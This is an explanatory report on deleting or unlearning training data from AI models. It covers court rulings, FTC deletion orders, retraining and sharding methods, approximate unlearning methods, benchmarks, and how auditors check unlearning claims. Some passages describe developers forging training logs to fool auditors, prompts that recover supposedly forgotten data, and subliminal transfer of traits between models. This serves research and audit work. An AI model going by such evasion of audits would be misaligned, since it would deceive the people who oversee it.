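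An order to stop storing a song in a model is hard to carry out. Suno could retrain without the songs, try to edit them out of the weights, or withdraw the models from Germany. The models ran on German servers, and moving them abroad might end the storage in Germany but not the ban on offering them there. A lawyer at Bird & Bird expected companies to respond to the OpenAI ruling with internal guidelines, output filters, and licensing or retraining for future versions, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. A filter would prevent infringing outputs, but under the court's theory it would leave the copy in place.

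The EU's highest court could settle the question, but it may not do so soon. One issue in *Like Company*, the Hungarian publisher's case against Google, is whether training involves reproduction. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying before and during training, and warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. He advises the court to declare both questions about training inadmissible. He cites the lack of evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles, and argues that the publisher's special right covers "online use" of a press publication, which training is not (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26*, 2026). The opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges follow it, they will decide the case without ruling on weights.

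Whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on could determine whether a US court may order it destroyed. The Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, and the *New York Times* asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find little help on the question in the statute or earlier cases. They expect courts to look at what a model does and to find a copy of a work in it only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such suits, but he had no clients as of July 2026.

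If courts settle on extraction as the test, most data owners will have no claim against the weights. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the texts their test had correctly identified as training data. The photographer's essays could likewise have influenced a model without being "in" it for legal purposes. A test based on outputs also gives developers a reason to hide the evidence. Freshfields points out that better output filters would make it harder for owners to show that a model contains their work.

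### When the weights contain personal data

Data protection law applies a similar test to people rather than works. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said that whether weights are anonymous depends on the model. Many developers had argued that weights are anonymous because they contain only numbers, not names or records. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the probability of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, both directly from the model and through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should examine the developer's documentation and testing case by case.

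If a developer trained a model unlawfully and personal data remain in it, a regulator can fine the developer, restrict the use of the model, or order the developer to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If erasing only those data isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole training set or of the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the board considers that the regulation no longer covers the model's operation and that the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

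A person whose medical records were used in training might find that last conclusion hard to accept, because the developer keeps a model that her records improved, while her remedy covers only what happened during training. American regulators have extended the remedy to the model itself in several cases.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to delete algorithms derived from improperly obtained data. In 2021 it applied the same remedy to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users that it would delete their photos when they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them, and it used some users' photos to develop face recognition. The order required the company to delete the retained photos and the models and algorithms it had developed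 with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then one of the commissioners, welcomed the order because it made Everalbum forfeit what it had gained through deception. He noted that companies in some earlier settlements had kept technology that derived much of its value from wrongly obtained data.

The FTC used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' consent. It later used it against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Anthropic's settlement with book authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* resembles these cases but does not require the company to delete or retrain its models.

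| Case | What had to be destroyed | Were models covered? | Who certified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, and face data used without consent | Yes, those developed with users' photos | The company, in writing |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Data collected from children without parental consent | Yes, those developed with that data | The company, in writing |
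| Rite Aid (2023) | Photos and videos from its face recognition system | Yes, including work that others had derived from them | The company, which also had to ask recipients to confirm deletion |
| *Bartz* settlement (2025) | Books downloaded from two pirate libraries, and copies made from those files | No | Anthropic, in writing |

The *Bartz* settlement does not require Anthropic to change any model, because the judge had already ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use. He also ruled that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files within 30 days of final judgment, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The agreement settles claims about past conduct and does not license future training.

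In each case, the company that had broken the rules, or was accused of breaking them, confirmed the destruction itself. Such certificates are some evidence of deletion, because a false statement to the FTC carries serious legal risk and former employees might reveal it, but outsiders cannot check them. Deletion is also unusually hard to demonstrate, because finding an empty folder does not rule out a backup elsewhere. At most, an auditor can inspect the servers that held the model and test whether the company's service still behaves like the old model.

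Deletion can also hurt other data owners. If a developer destroys its corpus and its model, a photographer who later wants to know whether it used her pictures has nothing to search. OpenAI's deletion of two datasets of books had this effect on the authors who later sued it. A court could have a neutral party keep a sealed copy, but then the deletion would be incomplete.

The FTC's orders concerned products with a limited purpose, built largely from the data in dispute. Deleting a general-purpose model over 200 photographs in a set of 5.85 billion would be a different decision. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue for matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted removal for lesser violations and deletion of the whole model for the gravest. They also warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability. Proportionality is sensible for any single case,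 but the more people's data a developer uses without permission, the smaller each person's share becomes, and the harder it is for any one of them to justify deletion. A regulator can avoid this problem by acting for all of them at once.

### Starting the training again

A developer that wants to keep offering a product has to replace the deleted model. The simplest form of exact unlearning is to remove the unwanted data, called the *forget set*, from the corpus and train again from random weights on what remains. The forget set has no influence on the new model because the training program never reads it.

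The cost depends on the data that stays. A common estimate of the arithmetic involved in training a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. By Meta's account the training took 30.8 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour that is about $62 million, and a cluster of 16,000 processors would need about 80 days. The developer would then have to repeat the later training that turns the model into a chatbot, along with the safety tests.

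Removing the photographer's essays reduces D by a negligible amount, so retraining to honor her request alone costs as much as retraining to honor 10,000 requests together. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to save up requests for the next model they already plan to train. This is much cheaper, but the old model stays in use until then. It also works only if the next model starts from random weights, and developers often build a new version by training an old one further.

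A developer that saved checkpoints could return to the last one from before the model saw any of the forget set and continue training without that data. This is as exact as retraining from scratch, and for a single item it saves half the work on average if the program reads the data once in random order. If *m* items are scattered at random through the run, the first appears, on average, after 1/(*m* + 1) of the training, so the saving shrinks quickly as *m* grows. For 200 photographs, it is about 0.5%, and the developer has to redo the other 99.5%.

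Retraining also removes only the copies the developer finds. If a fan's blog has a cropped copy of the harbor picture and the search misses it, the new model learns from the picture again. The developer may still truthfully report that it removed every file in the forget set.

An auditor cannot confirm the retraining by looking at the new weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that different datasets can lead to the same model. Each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and other examples can have nearly the same average. For every step that used the photographer's work, a dishonest developer could find substitutes that would have moved the weights in almost the same way and write those into the training log. The developer would then have a plausible record of training without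 her work while keeping the original model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only make an auditable claim about the procedure it followed.

The auditor therefore needs to be involved before the retraining starts. The developer can commit to the cleaned corpus, and the auditor can search it for the photographer's work and choose the random seed. A new seed changes the course of training, which makes it much harder to pass off the old weights as new ones. The auditor still has to establish that the run used this corpus, either by replaying parts of the run or by checking a cryptographic proof.

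### Splitting the data into shards

Retraining would take less computation if each item of data affected only part of the model. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, introduces a method for this called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the training data into non-overlapping *shards* and trains a separate model on each one. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. When an owner asks for removal, the developer deletes her data from its shard and retrains that shard's model. The other models were not trained on her data, so they can stay as they are.

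With 20 equal shards, one request costs a twentieth of the original training. The advantage shrinks when requests accumulate. If *k* requests fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

For 20 requests and 20 shards, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For 60 requests, it is 95%. Handling the requests one at a time takes more computation, and 20 of them would take as much as training everything once.

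Using more shards reduces the share affected by deletion requests, but a developer would need about 9,500 to keep that share below 10% after 1,000 random requests. Dividing LAION-5B that way would leave about 600,000 pictures per shard, far too few to train a good image generator. The system would also have to run 9,500 models for each picture it produced.

Slicing reduces retraining further. The developer trains each shard's model in stages, first on one slice of the shard, then on two, then on three, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice. To remove an item, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved before that item's slice was added and retrains from there without the item. If every stage passes over its data the same number of times and there are R slices, a removal takes on average (2R + 1)/(3R) of the computation needed to retrain on the whole shard. This fraction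 approaches two thirds as R grows, so slicing makes removal at most about one and a half times as fast.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured the overall speedup when deletion requests covered about 0.003% of the data. Compared with full retraining, SISA was 4.63 times as fast on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the models there started from weights trained on other data to limit the loss of accuracy. The ImageNet result matters most here because training a modern generative model is harder still and depends even more on learning from all the data together. In LAION-5B, 0.003% would be about 175,000 pictures, enough to put thousands in each of 20 shards.

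How many shards an owner's request affects depends on how the developer assigns the data. If it scatters the photographer's 200 pictures at random over 20 shards, her request will almost certainly affect all 20. Her request would affect only one shard if the developer kept each owner's data together, but for that it would need a provenance record naming the owners before it starts training, and it rarely has one for pictures from the open web. It could at least use content fingerprints to put copies of the same picture in the same shard.

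SISA has a subtler weakness when people decide what to remove after seeing what the model does, as owners do when they file a request because a chatbot recited their essay. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Varun Gupta and colleagues show that the deletion guarantee can then fail. The choice of remaining data depends partly on the old model's behavior, so the retrained model can carry information about what was deleted. They demonstrated an attack on SISA with small image datasets. It is much less clear whether the effect would matter in a large system with ordinary requests.

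SISA would make an auditor's work easier. If the developer has committed to every shard and every shard's model, the auditor can use the hashes to confirm that 19 of the 20 models are unchanged, then replay the retraining of the remaining one with a twentieth of the compute. The auditor must still search the other 19 shards for copies of the photographer's work. Otherwise the developer could remove one copy and retrain one model while other copies still influence the remaining models.

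### Keeping the data outside the weights

Developers can also avoid training on sensitive material and let the model look it up when needed. Many chatbots already do this for news. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Deleting a document from the searchable collection takes effect at the next question and requires no retraining.

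*SILO Language Models* (2023), by Sewon Min, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, builds the idea into the model more deeply. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights only on text in the public domain or under permissive licenses, and put riskier text such as books and news in a separate *datastore*. In one version, the system records for every position in the stored text a list of numbers that represents the context, together with the word that came next. When the model writes, it searches for stored contexts similar to the current one and mixes what followed them into its own prediction:

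p(next word) = λ × p_store(next word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(next word)

Here λ sets how much the store counts. If the photographer withdraws her essay, the operator deletes the entries that came from it, and p_store immediately becomes what it would have been without the essay. The weights need no change because the model was never trained on the essay.

Without the datastore, the model did badly on kinds of text that are rare in permissively licensed sources. Adding the datastore closed 90% of the gap between it and a model trained on the Pile, a more varied corpus made up mostly of material with higher legal risk. The result is encouraging, but it measures how well a small model predicts text, not how well it reasons or answers questions. Searching a very large datastore for each new word is also slow.

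An auditor with access to the datastore can search it for a distinctive sentence, which is far easier than looking for traces in weights. The auditor also needs to check the model's training data, the datastore's backups, and the service people use, which might be running on a different datastore from the one the auditor saw. A user who asks about a deleted essay cannot tell whether an answer comes from the datastore, the weights, or someone else's page about the essay.

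Moving data into a store does not settle whether the developer may use it. In *Like Company*, Szpunar considers the questions about retrieval to be the relevant ones. He advises the court that a chatbot can, in some circumstances, infringe publishers' rights by retrieving press articles and reusing them in its answers. A developer that chose this design to make deletion easy would still need permission, or a legal exception, for what its chatbot retrieves.

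### Modules that come off

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, lets an owner contribute training and take it back later. It is a *mixture of experts*, a network with several interchangeable parts called experts and a *router* that decides how much each one contributes to a given word. All participants start from the same public model. An owner, such as a newspaper, trains a new expert on its own computers, next to a frozen copy of the public expert so that the two learn to work together. It then hands over the finished expert and a set of numbers that tells the router when to use it, without ever handing over the articles. In simplified form, a layer of the combined model computes

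output = r₀ × E₀(x) + r₁ × E₁(x) + … + rₙ × Eₙ(x)

where E₀ is the public expert, the others belong to the owners, and the r values are the router's weights for the input x. To withdraw, the newspaper has its expert and its routing numbers deleted. Since the other owners trained their experts without it, what remains is the model that would have existed if the newspaper had never joined.

The institute tested versions with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' experts improved on the public model by a relative 41% on average, and the combined model beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by about 10%. It also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data without restriction, using the same amount of computation. When the researchers removed the news expert, the score for generating news fell, while scores on the other tasks changed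 little. When an owner withdraws, the model therefore loses mostly what it learned from that owner's data.

The method suits an organization with enough material to train an expert. It does little for one essayist, whose texts would share an expert with thousands of other people's. Deleting that expert because she objected would also remove everyone else's contribution, and retraining it without her texts would bring back the problem that shards have. Copies of her essays on the open web might also be in the training data of the public model, which nobody can detach. If the operator fine-tunes the router or the whole model with all the experts in place, some of the information in the newspaper's expert can move into parts that remain after that expert is deleted.

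An auditor can confirm fairly easily that a module has been removed. The operator can publish hashes of the experts in use, and an auditor with access to the servers can check that the withdrawn expert is gone and that the others have not changed, which also rules out later fine-tuning. Confirming that no other participant trained on the same articles is harder, because the design keeps each owner's data private and the auditor would have to ask every participant for access.

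### Copies and descendants

All these methods change only the developer's copy of a model. Anyone could download the weights of the early Stable Diffusion versions, which were small enough to fit on a memory stick. In August 2024 Runway, which had helped develop the model, removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Users who had saved the weights soon put them back online. A court could order Runway or Stability AI to stop distributing a model, but it would have no practical way to reach everyone who already has a copy.

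Models kept on a company's own servers are easier to withdraw, but copies still accumulate. The developer has checkpoints, backups, compressed versions for cheaper hardware, and perhaps a copy with a cloud provider that sells access to it. An order that names only "the model" may not cover all of them. The FTC's broader wording covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and in the Rite Aid case the company also had to notify outside recipients.

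That wording also reaches descendants in the company's hands. If someone fine-tunes a model, the new weights are the old ones plus a change:

W_new = W_old + Δ

The effect of the photographer's pictures on W_old is still in the sum, except where further training happens to overwrite it. In the OLMo experiment, the later chatbot training erased little of the trace that inserted documents had left. Retraining the parent does not change its descendants. Their makers would have to repeat their own training on the new parent, since adding the old Δ to different weights generally does not work. Finding all the descendants would also be difficult, because most model pages on Hugging Face do not list an original model.

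A model's influence is even harder to trace after *distillation*, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. The new model may have a different design and share no weights with the old one. A passage that the old model memorized can appear word for word in those outputs, but the influence of most works is too diffuse for anyone to identify there.

Even a perfect search of that text for the owner's work may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a second model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same original model. The experiment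 tested a preference rather than a memorized work, so it does not show that a photograph can be passed on this way. But it does mean that failing to find the owner's work in the generated data is poor evidence that the new model inherited nothing from the old one.

A developer that deletes a model and retrains without an owner's data can bring back that data's influence by accident if it uses the old model to caption pictures, write practice problems or grade answers for the new one.

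## Editing a trained model so that it forgets

A developer that does not want to retrain a model can instead change the finished weights, an approach called approximate unlearning. Its main attraction is that it takes less computation. The computation needed for retraining depends on the data that stays, while that needed for an edit depends mostly on the data to be removed, called the forget set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such methods, requires that the computation grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set.

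The edited model should resemble one trained without the forget set. Xue and colleagues distinguish two kinds of resemblance. The edited model's weights can be close to those of a retrained model, or it can behave similarly when asked about the forgotten material. Most methods for language models aim only for similar behavior, so the weights may still contain information from the forget set.

### Training in reverse

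The simplest unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, raises the loss on the forget set, which training had lowered. Because this can damage everything else the model does, developers usually also keep the loss low on the *retain set*, the training data that stays. They look for weights θ that minimize

J(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights in the model, L_forget is the average loss on the forget set, and L_retain is the average loss on the retain set or a sample of it. The number λ sets how much preserving the rest counts. Each step of the edit is

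new weights = old weights + η × g_forget − η × λ × g_retain

where g_forget and g_retain are the gradients of the two average losses, and η is the step size. This is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed for the forget set.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea as approximately reverting the original training. The approximation is loose because the model's weights, and therefore the gradients, have changed since it first trained on the photographer's essay.

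Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit. Even after the model assigns almost no probability to an essay, each step changes the weights about as much as before. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the first term of J with

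L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + rᵝ), where r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

In this formula, x is a prompt and y is the text that follows it in the forget set. The probability of y is π_θ(y | x) under the model being edited and π_ref(y | x) under a frozen copy of the original. The ratio r therefore starts at 1 and falls as the edit proceeds. The positive number β, often 0.1, controls how soon the updates weaken as r falls.

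NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push for each text by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ), where r is the text's current probability under the model divided by its probability before unlearning. This factor is 1 at the start. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and each token has become two and a half times less likely. Then r is about 10⁻²⁰, and with β = 0.1 the push has shrunk to 2% of its starting strength, so further training can act mainly on other answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove for a simplified model that NPO drifts toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

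A later variant, SimNPO, drops the frozen copy. Another, AltPO, adds a reward for a plausible alternative answer, which makes nonsense less likely. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know".

Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alters a language model's *internal representations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. RMU changes the weights so that texts from the forget set produce lists pointing in an arbitrary direction, which later layers can make little use of. It also penalizes changes to the lists for other texts. A cruder method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, measures how its weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original weights.

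### What a proof would guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that it worked. *Certified unlearning* does. For every set S of possible outcomes, it requires

P(U in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R in S) + δ

P(R in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U in S) + δ

Here U is the unlearned model, R is a model trained only on the retain set, and the probabilities reflect the random choices in training and unlearning. S is a set of models, such as those that recite the photographer's essay or those that a membership test would flag. ε limits how much likelier any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ allows a small additional difference in probability.

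At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.1. If a retrained model would recite the essay with a probability of 1%, the unlearned model may recite it with a probability of at most about 1.1%, plus δ. If δ is zero, an auditor who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to have been retrained or unlearned could never become more than 52.5% sure of either. At ε = 50, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹. An outcome with a one-in-a-trillion chance after retraining could be certain after unlearning, so the guarantee is worthless. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) often found values of ε above 50 for methods without a certificate.

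The proofs are easiest for models whose loss is *convex*, which roughly means shaped like a bowl. Some simple classifiers have a loss with a single lowest point, and training ends there whatever the order of the data. Removing an item moves that point slightly, and the developer can calculate approximately where it goes:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × g_forget

H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the bowl curves for the remaining data. Here, g_forget is the sum of the gradients on the forget set. Random noise then hides the small error that is left. With such a model, a developer can come close to subtracting one person's contribution.

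Language models do not have a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Their Hessians are also too large to work with, since the Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has 64 quintillion entries. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most certified methods require convexity, and only a few have proofs that cover losses like those of neural networks. One of these limits the size of the weights and adds noise during fine-tuning. Another, rewind-to-delete, has been formally analyzed only for training that uses the entire dataset at every step, which is impractical for a large language model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested these methods on small pictures and Shakespeare's text, not on anything like a commercial chatbot.

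Like retraining, even a valid certificate covers only the copies that the developer found and put in the forget set. It also does not guarantee that the unlearned model performs well, since a developer could satisfy the definition perfectly by replacing all the weights with random numbers.

### What the benchmarks found

Without a proof that an edit removed the data's influence, researchers have to compare the edited model with one retrained without that data. For the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors do not exist, the models could not have learned about them elsewhere, and fine-tuning a comparison model without them takes little compute. None of the unlearning methods they tried in 2024 was effective.

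TOFU's main score, "forget quality", comes from a statistical test of whether the edited model and the retrained model differ in how they treat right and wrong answers. A high score means the test found no clear difference. The smallest forget set has only 40 questions, so the test can easily miss a difference there.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on models with seven billion weights, using real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced recitation and factual recall to some degree, but they often made the models worse in general and worked poorly with large forget sets and successive requests. All but one left severe privacy leakage, meaning that a membership test could still detect that the forgotten texts had been in the training data.

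Making a model forget too much can leak private information. If the edited model predicts the photographer's essay far worse than comparable essays it was never trained on, the unusually high loss reveals that somebody removed it. Such an edit would hurt a person who wants to hide that their medical record was ever in the data.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, measured this effect for eight methods on TOFU, giving each method 27 attempts to find good settings. Some of their results, on scales from 0 to 1, were:

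| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership tests match those for the retrained model. The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting because some answers are guessable. Gradient ascent scores three times as high for forgetting, which is why its privacy score is almost zero. SimNPO comes closest to the retrained model overall, but Dorna and colleagues warn that combining the scores differently produces a very different ranking.

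*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compares ten unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text. It chooses the best version of each method by measuring forgetting and usefulness on the same test questions it reports, so those two scores are somewhat inflated. Its robustness scores are a fairer test because it did not use them to choose the versions.

A larger weakness of both TOFU and MUSE is that they fine-tune a finished model on the material and try to remove that material shortly afterward, whereas a photographer's essays would usually enter during the much longer pre-training. *Hubble* (2025) addresses this with pairs of models, one pre-trained with inserted book passages and biographies and the other without them. The largest models have eight billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens of text. The researchers tried to remove half of the passages they had inserted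 256 times each while keeping the other half.

None of the three methods tested, one of them RMU, reached the target. On the passages to be removed, all three made the model more like its twin that had never trained on them, but they also damaged its memory of passages that should have stayed. They seem to have weakened the model's memory of a whole kind of text instead of particular texts. If a developer used them on one photographer's essays, the model might get worse at what it learned from other photographers. The experiment used heavily repeated material, though. When a passage was inserted only once, simple membership tests did little better than chance on the same model, so they could hardly show whether an edit had removed anything.

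Newer work has not eliminated the trade-off. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on forgetting, resistance to recovery, and general ability. It included questions that require combining several facts, since a model may refuse to state a fact directly but still use it in an answer. In one experiment on a Llama model with eight billion weights, the method that scored highest on forgetting, at 93%, resisted most recovery attempts but halved the model's score on a set of general reasoning tasks. No method did well on all three measures with any model or dataset tested.

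### How removed material comes back

Testing an edited model only with ordinary questions can overstate how much it has forgotten. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied four methods to a small Llama model, and several reached a forget quality above 0.91. They then questioned the models with prompts designed to get around the edit. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies leaked information from the forget set, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. The test covered only two invented authors, and a human check agreed with the automated judge in seven of ten cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these limitations do not easily account for such a large gap between the two kinds of test.

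The material can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Companies routinely compress models by *quantization*, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its range. If an edit moved a weight by less than the gap between two of those values, rounding often gives it the same value it would have had without the edit. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had passed a privacy test failed it after compression.

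Further training can restore material that a model was edited to forget. Dorna and colleagues found that many edited models relearned the material faster than a model retrained without it learned it for the first time, which suggests that much of it had remained in the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which training on harmless, unrelated text restored abilities that researchers had tried to remove.

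A developer could edit a model in good faith, test it, and then undo part of the edit by compressing or fine-tuning the model in the next routine update. A test passed before that update is poor evidence about the model people use. With open weights the developer has even less control, because anyone who downloads the model can compress it or train it further.

### Why the training history matters

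Better methods might solve some of these problems, but *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies one that a large class of methods cannot avoid. Developers train a chatbot in stages, for example on web text, then instructions, then mathematics. Two models trained in the same stages but in a different order can end up with different weights, even if they answer many questions alike. A *local* unlearning method, such as plain gradient ascent or NPO without a retain term, uses only gradients from the forget set. If it also ignores the order of the stages, it applies the same rule to both models and cannot correct for the difference between them.

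Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent makes the difference grow. Their proof concerns linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, with more weights than the data can determine. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. After t steps it is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ × Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and M depends on the forget set and the step size. In the directions that the forget set affects, each step multiplies the difference by more than one. If the multiplier were 1.1, the difference would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions then drift so far apart that at most one of them can match a given retrained model.

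There is no such proof for language models, so Yu and colleagues ran experiments on five of them, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: instruction following, facts about TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. They tried the refusal stage in each of the four positions and kept the other three stages in the same order. Then they used the same method to remove the refusal training.

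All four versions of a model share one target, because retraining without the refusals leaves the same three stages in the same order. The versions still diverged within a few steps of unlearning. In the larger models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the model had been trained on the refusals. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the material last. In a separate experiment with six training orders, removing one wording of an answer also suppressed a second wording in two of the orders but not in the other four.

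A method for removing data can therefore have at most two of three properties: it ignores the training history, it uses only the forget set, and its result matches retraining. This limit does not rule out methods that also use the retain set, models trained to make later removal easier, or certified methods with stronger assumptions. The original developer may still have the retain set, but using enough of it makes the edit take more computation. A company that downloaded somebody else's model often has neither the data nor the history, so the limit is much harder for it to avoid.

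### Removing data and suppressing outputs

An edited model that matches a retrained one might still not give the photographer what she wants. Bogen and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers, several of whom work at AI companies, argue that people use "unlearning" to mean both removing training data's influence from a model's weights and suppressing content in its outputs. They class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, even those that change the weights, because these methods make unwanted outputs less likely but don't ensure that the data has no influence.

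Removing data from a model does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar content. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses, but it can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. Deleting the studio's pictures and retraining would not have prevented this. Similarly, a model might produce a person's phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general, or infer their health from data about similar people and details in the user's prompt.

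A developer could remove more, but it is unclear where to stop. To prevent every imitation of Spider-Man, it might have to remove comic books, spiders and combinations of red and blue, which would also prevent many lawful uses of them. Requests about personal data raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If someone asks a developer to remove pictures of them, it has to decide whether that includes family photographs and pictures of crowds with them in the background.

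An owner who objects only to the use of her work without consent may not mind if the model can still produce similar pictures by other means. But a developer accused of copying might use that ability as a defense, by retraining without the plaintiff's work, getting a similar output, and claiming that the work made no difference. Bogen and colleagues reject this defense as unreliable because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data, and two training runs on identical data can give different outputs.

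### The case for imperfect forgetting

Approximate unlearning can still reduce harm. If an edit makes a chatbot much less likely to recite a private address, the person who lives there is better off, even if a determined expert could recover the address. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, with a possible extension, and retraining a large model can take longer than that. An edit could also protect the person until the developer trains its next model without the data.

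Edits are also useful when other people can download a model's weights. A company can filter the outputs of a model on its own servers, but the filter is not part of the weights. Downloaded copies do contain the edit, although later training may weaken it.

There is some legal precedent for accepting suppression. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, and Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. They suggest that regulators could judge developers by whether they made reasonable efforts to remove data and suppress related outputs. They doubt that the technology will improve much soon.

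The strongest argument against this approach is that developers may overstate what an edit has done. A company that has made its model less likely to recite a work may tell the owner that it has "removed" the work, and she may then give up a claim to compensation or retraining. Describing the edit accurately, as suppression with a measured failure rate, would avoid much of that harm. Testing edits on real requests would also help. The benchmark experiments used forget sets chosen by researchers, often invented or heavily repeated, while a real request might concern a single essay with an unknown number of copies, and a model that the developer updates every few weeks.

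## Checking a claim that data was unlearned

Suppose a developer tells the photographer that it has unlearned her pictures. The claim can be wrong because the unlearning method doesn't work or because the developer never ran it, and evidence on one point doesn't help with the other. Researchers can test whether a method works by running it on models they control. But to find out whether a particular developer ran it, an auditor needs evidence about that developer's model, and the developer may be lying.

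### Comparing an edited model with a retrained one

The usual way to judge an unlearning method is to compare the model it produces with one retrained without the forget set. In a *two-sample test*, the auditor collects samples from both models and computes a distance between the two groups of samples. The auditor then pools the samples, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and computes the distance for each split. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ. When the models don't differ, the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

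The auditor can also allow a small difference, set by ε, the limit on how much likelier any outcome may be under unlearning than under retraining. The distance is then the *hockey-stick divergence*:

HS = the largest value, over all sets S, of P(U in S) − e^ε × P(R in S)

U is the unlearned model and R is the retrained model. If HS is zero, and stays zero when U and R are swapped, the method meets the definition of certified unlearning for that ε, with δ = 0.

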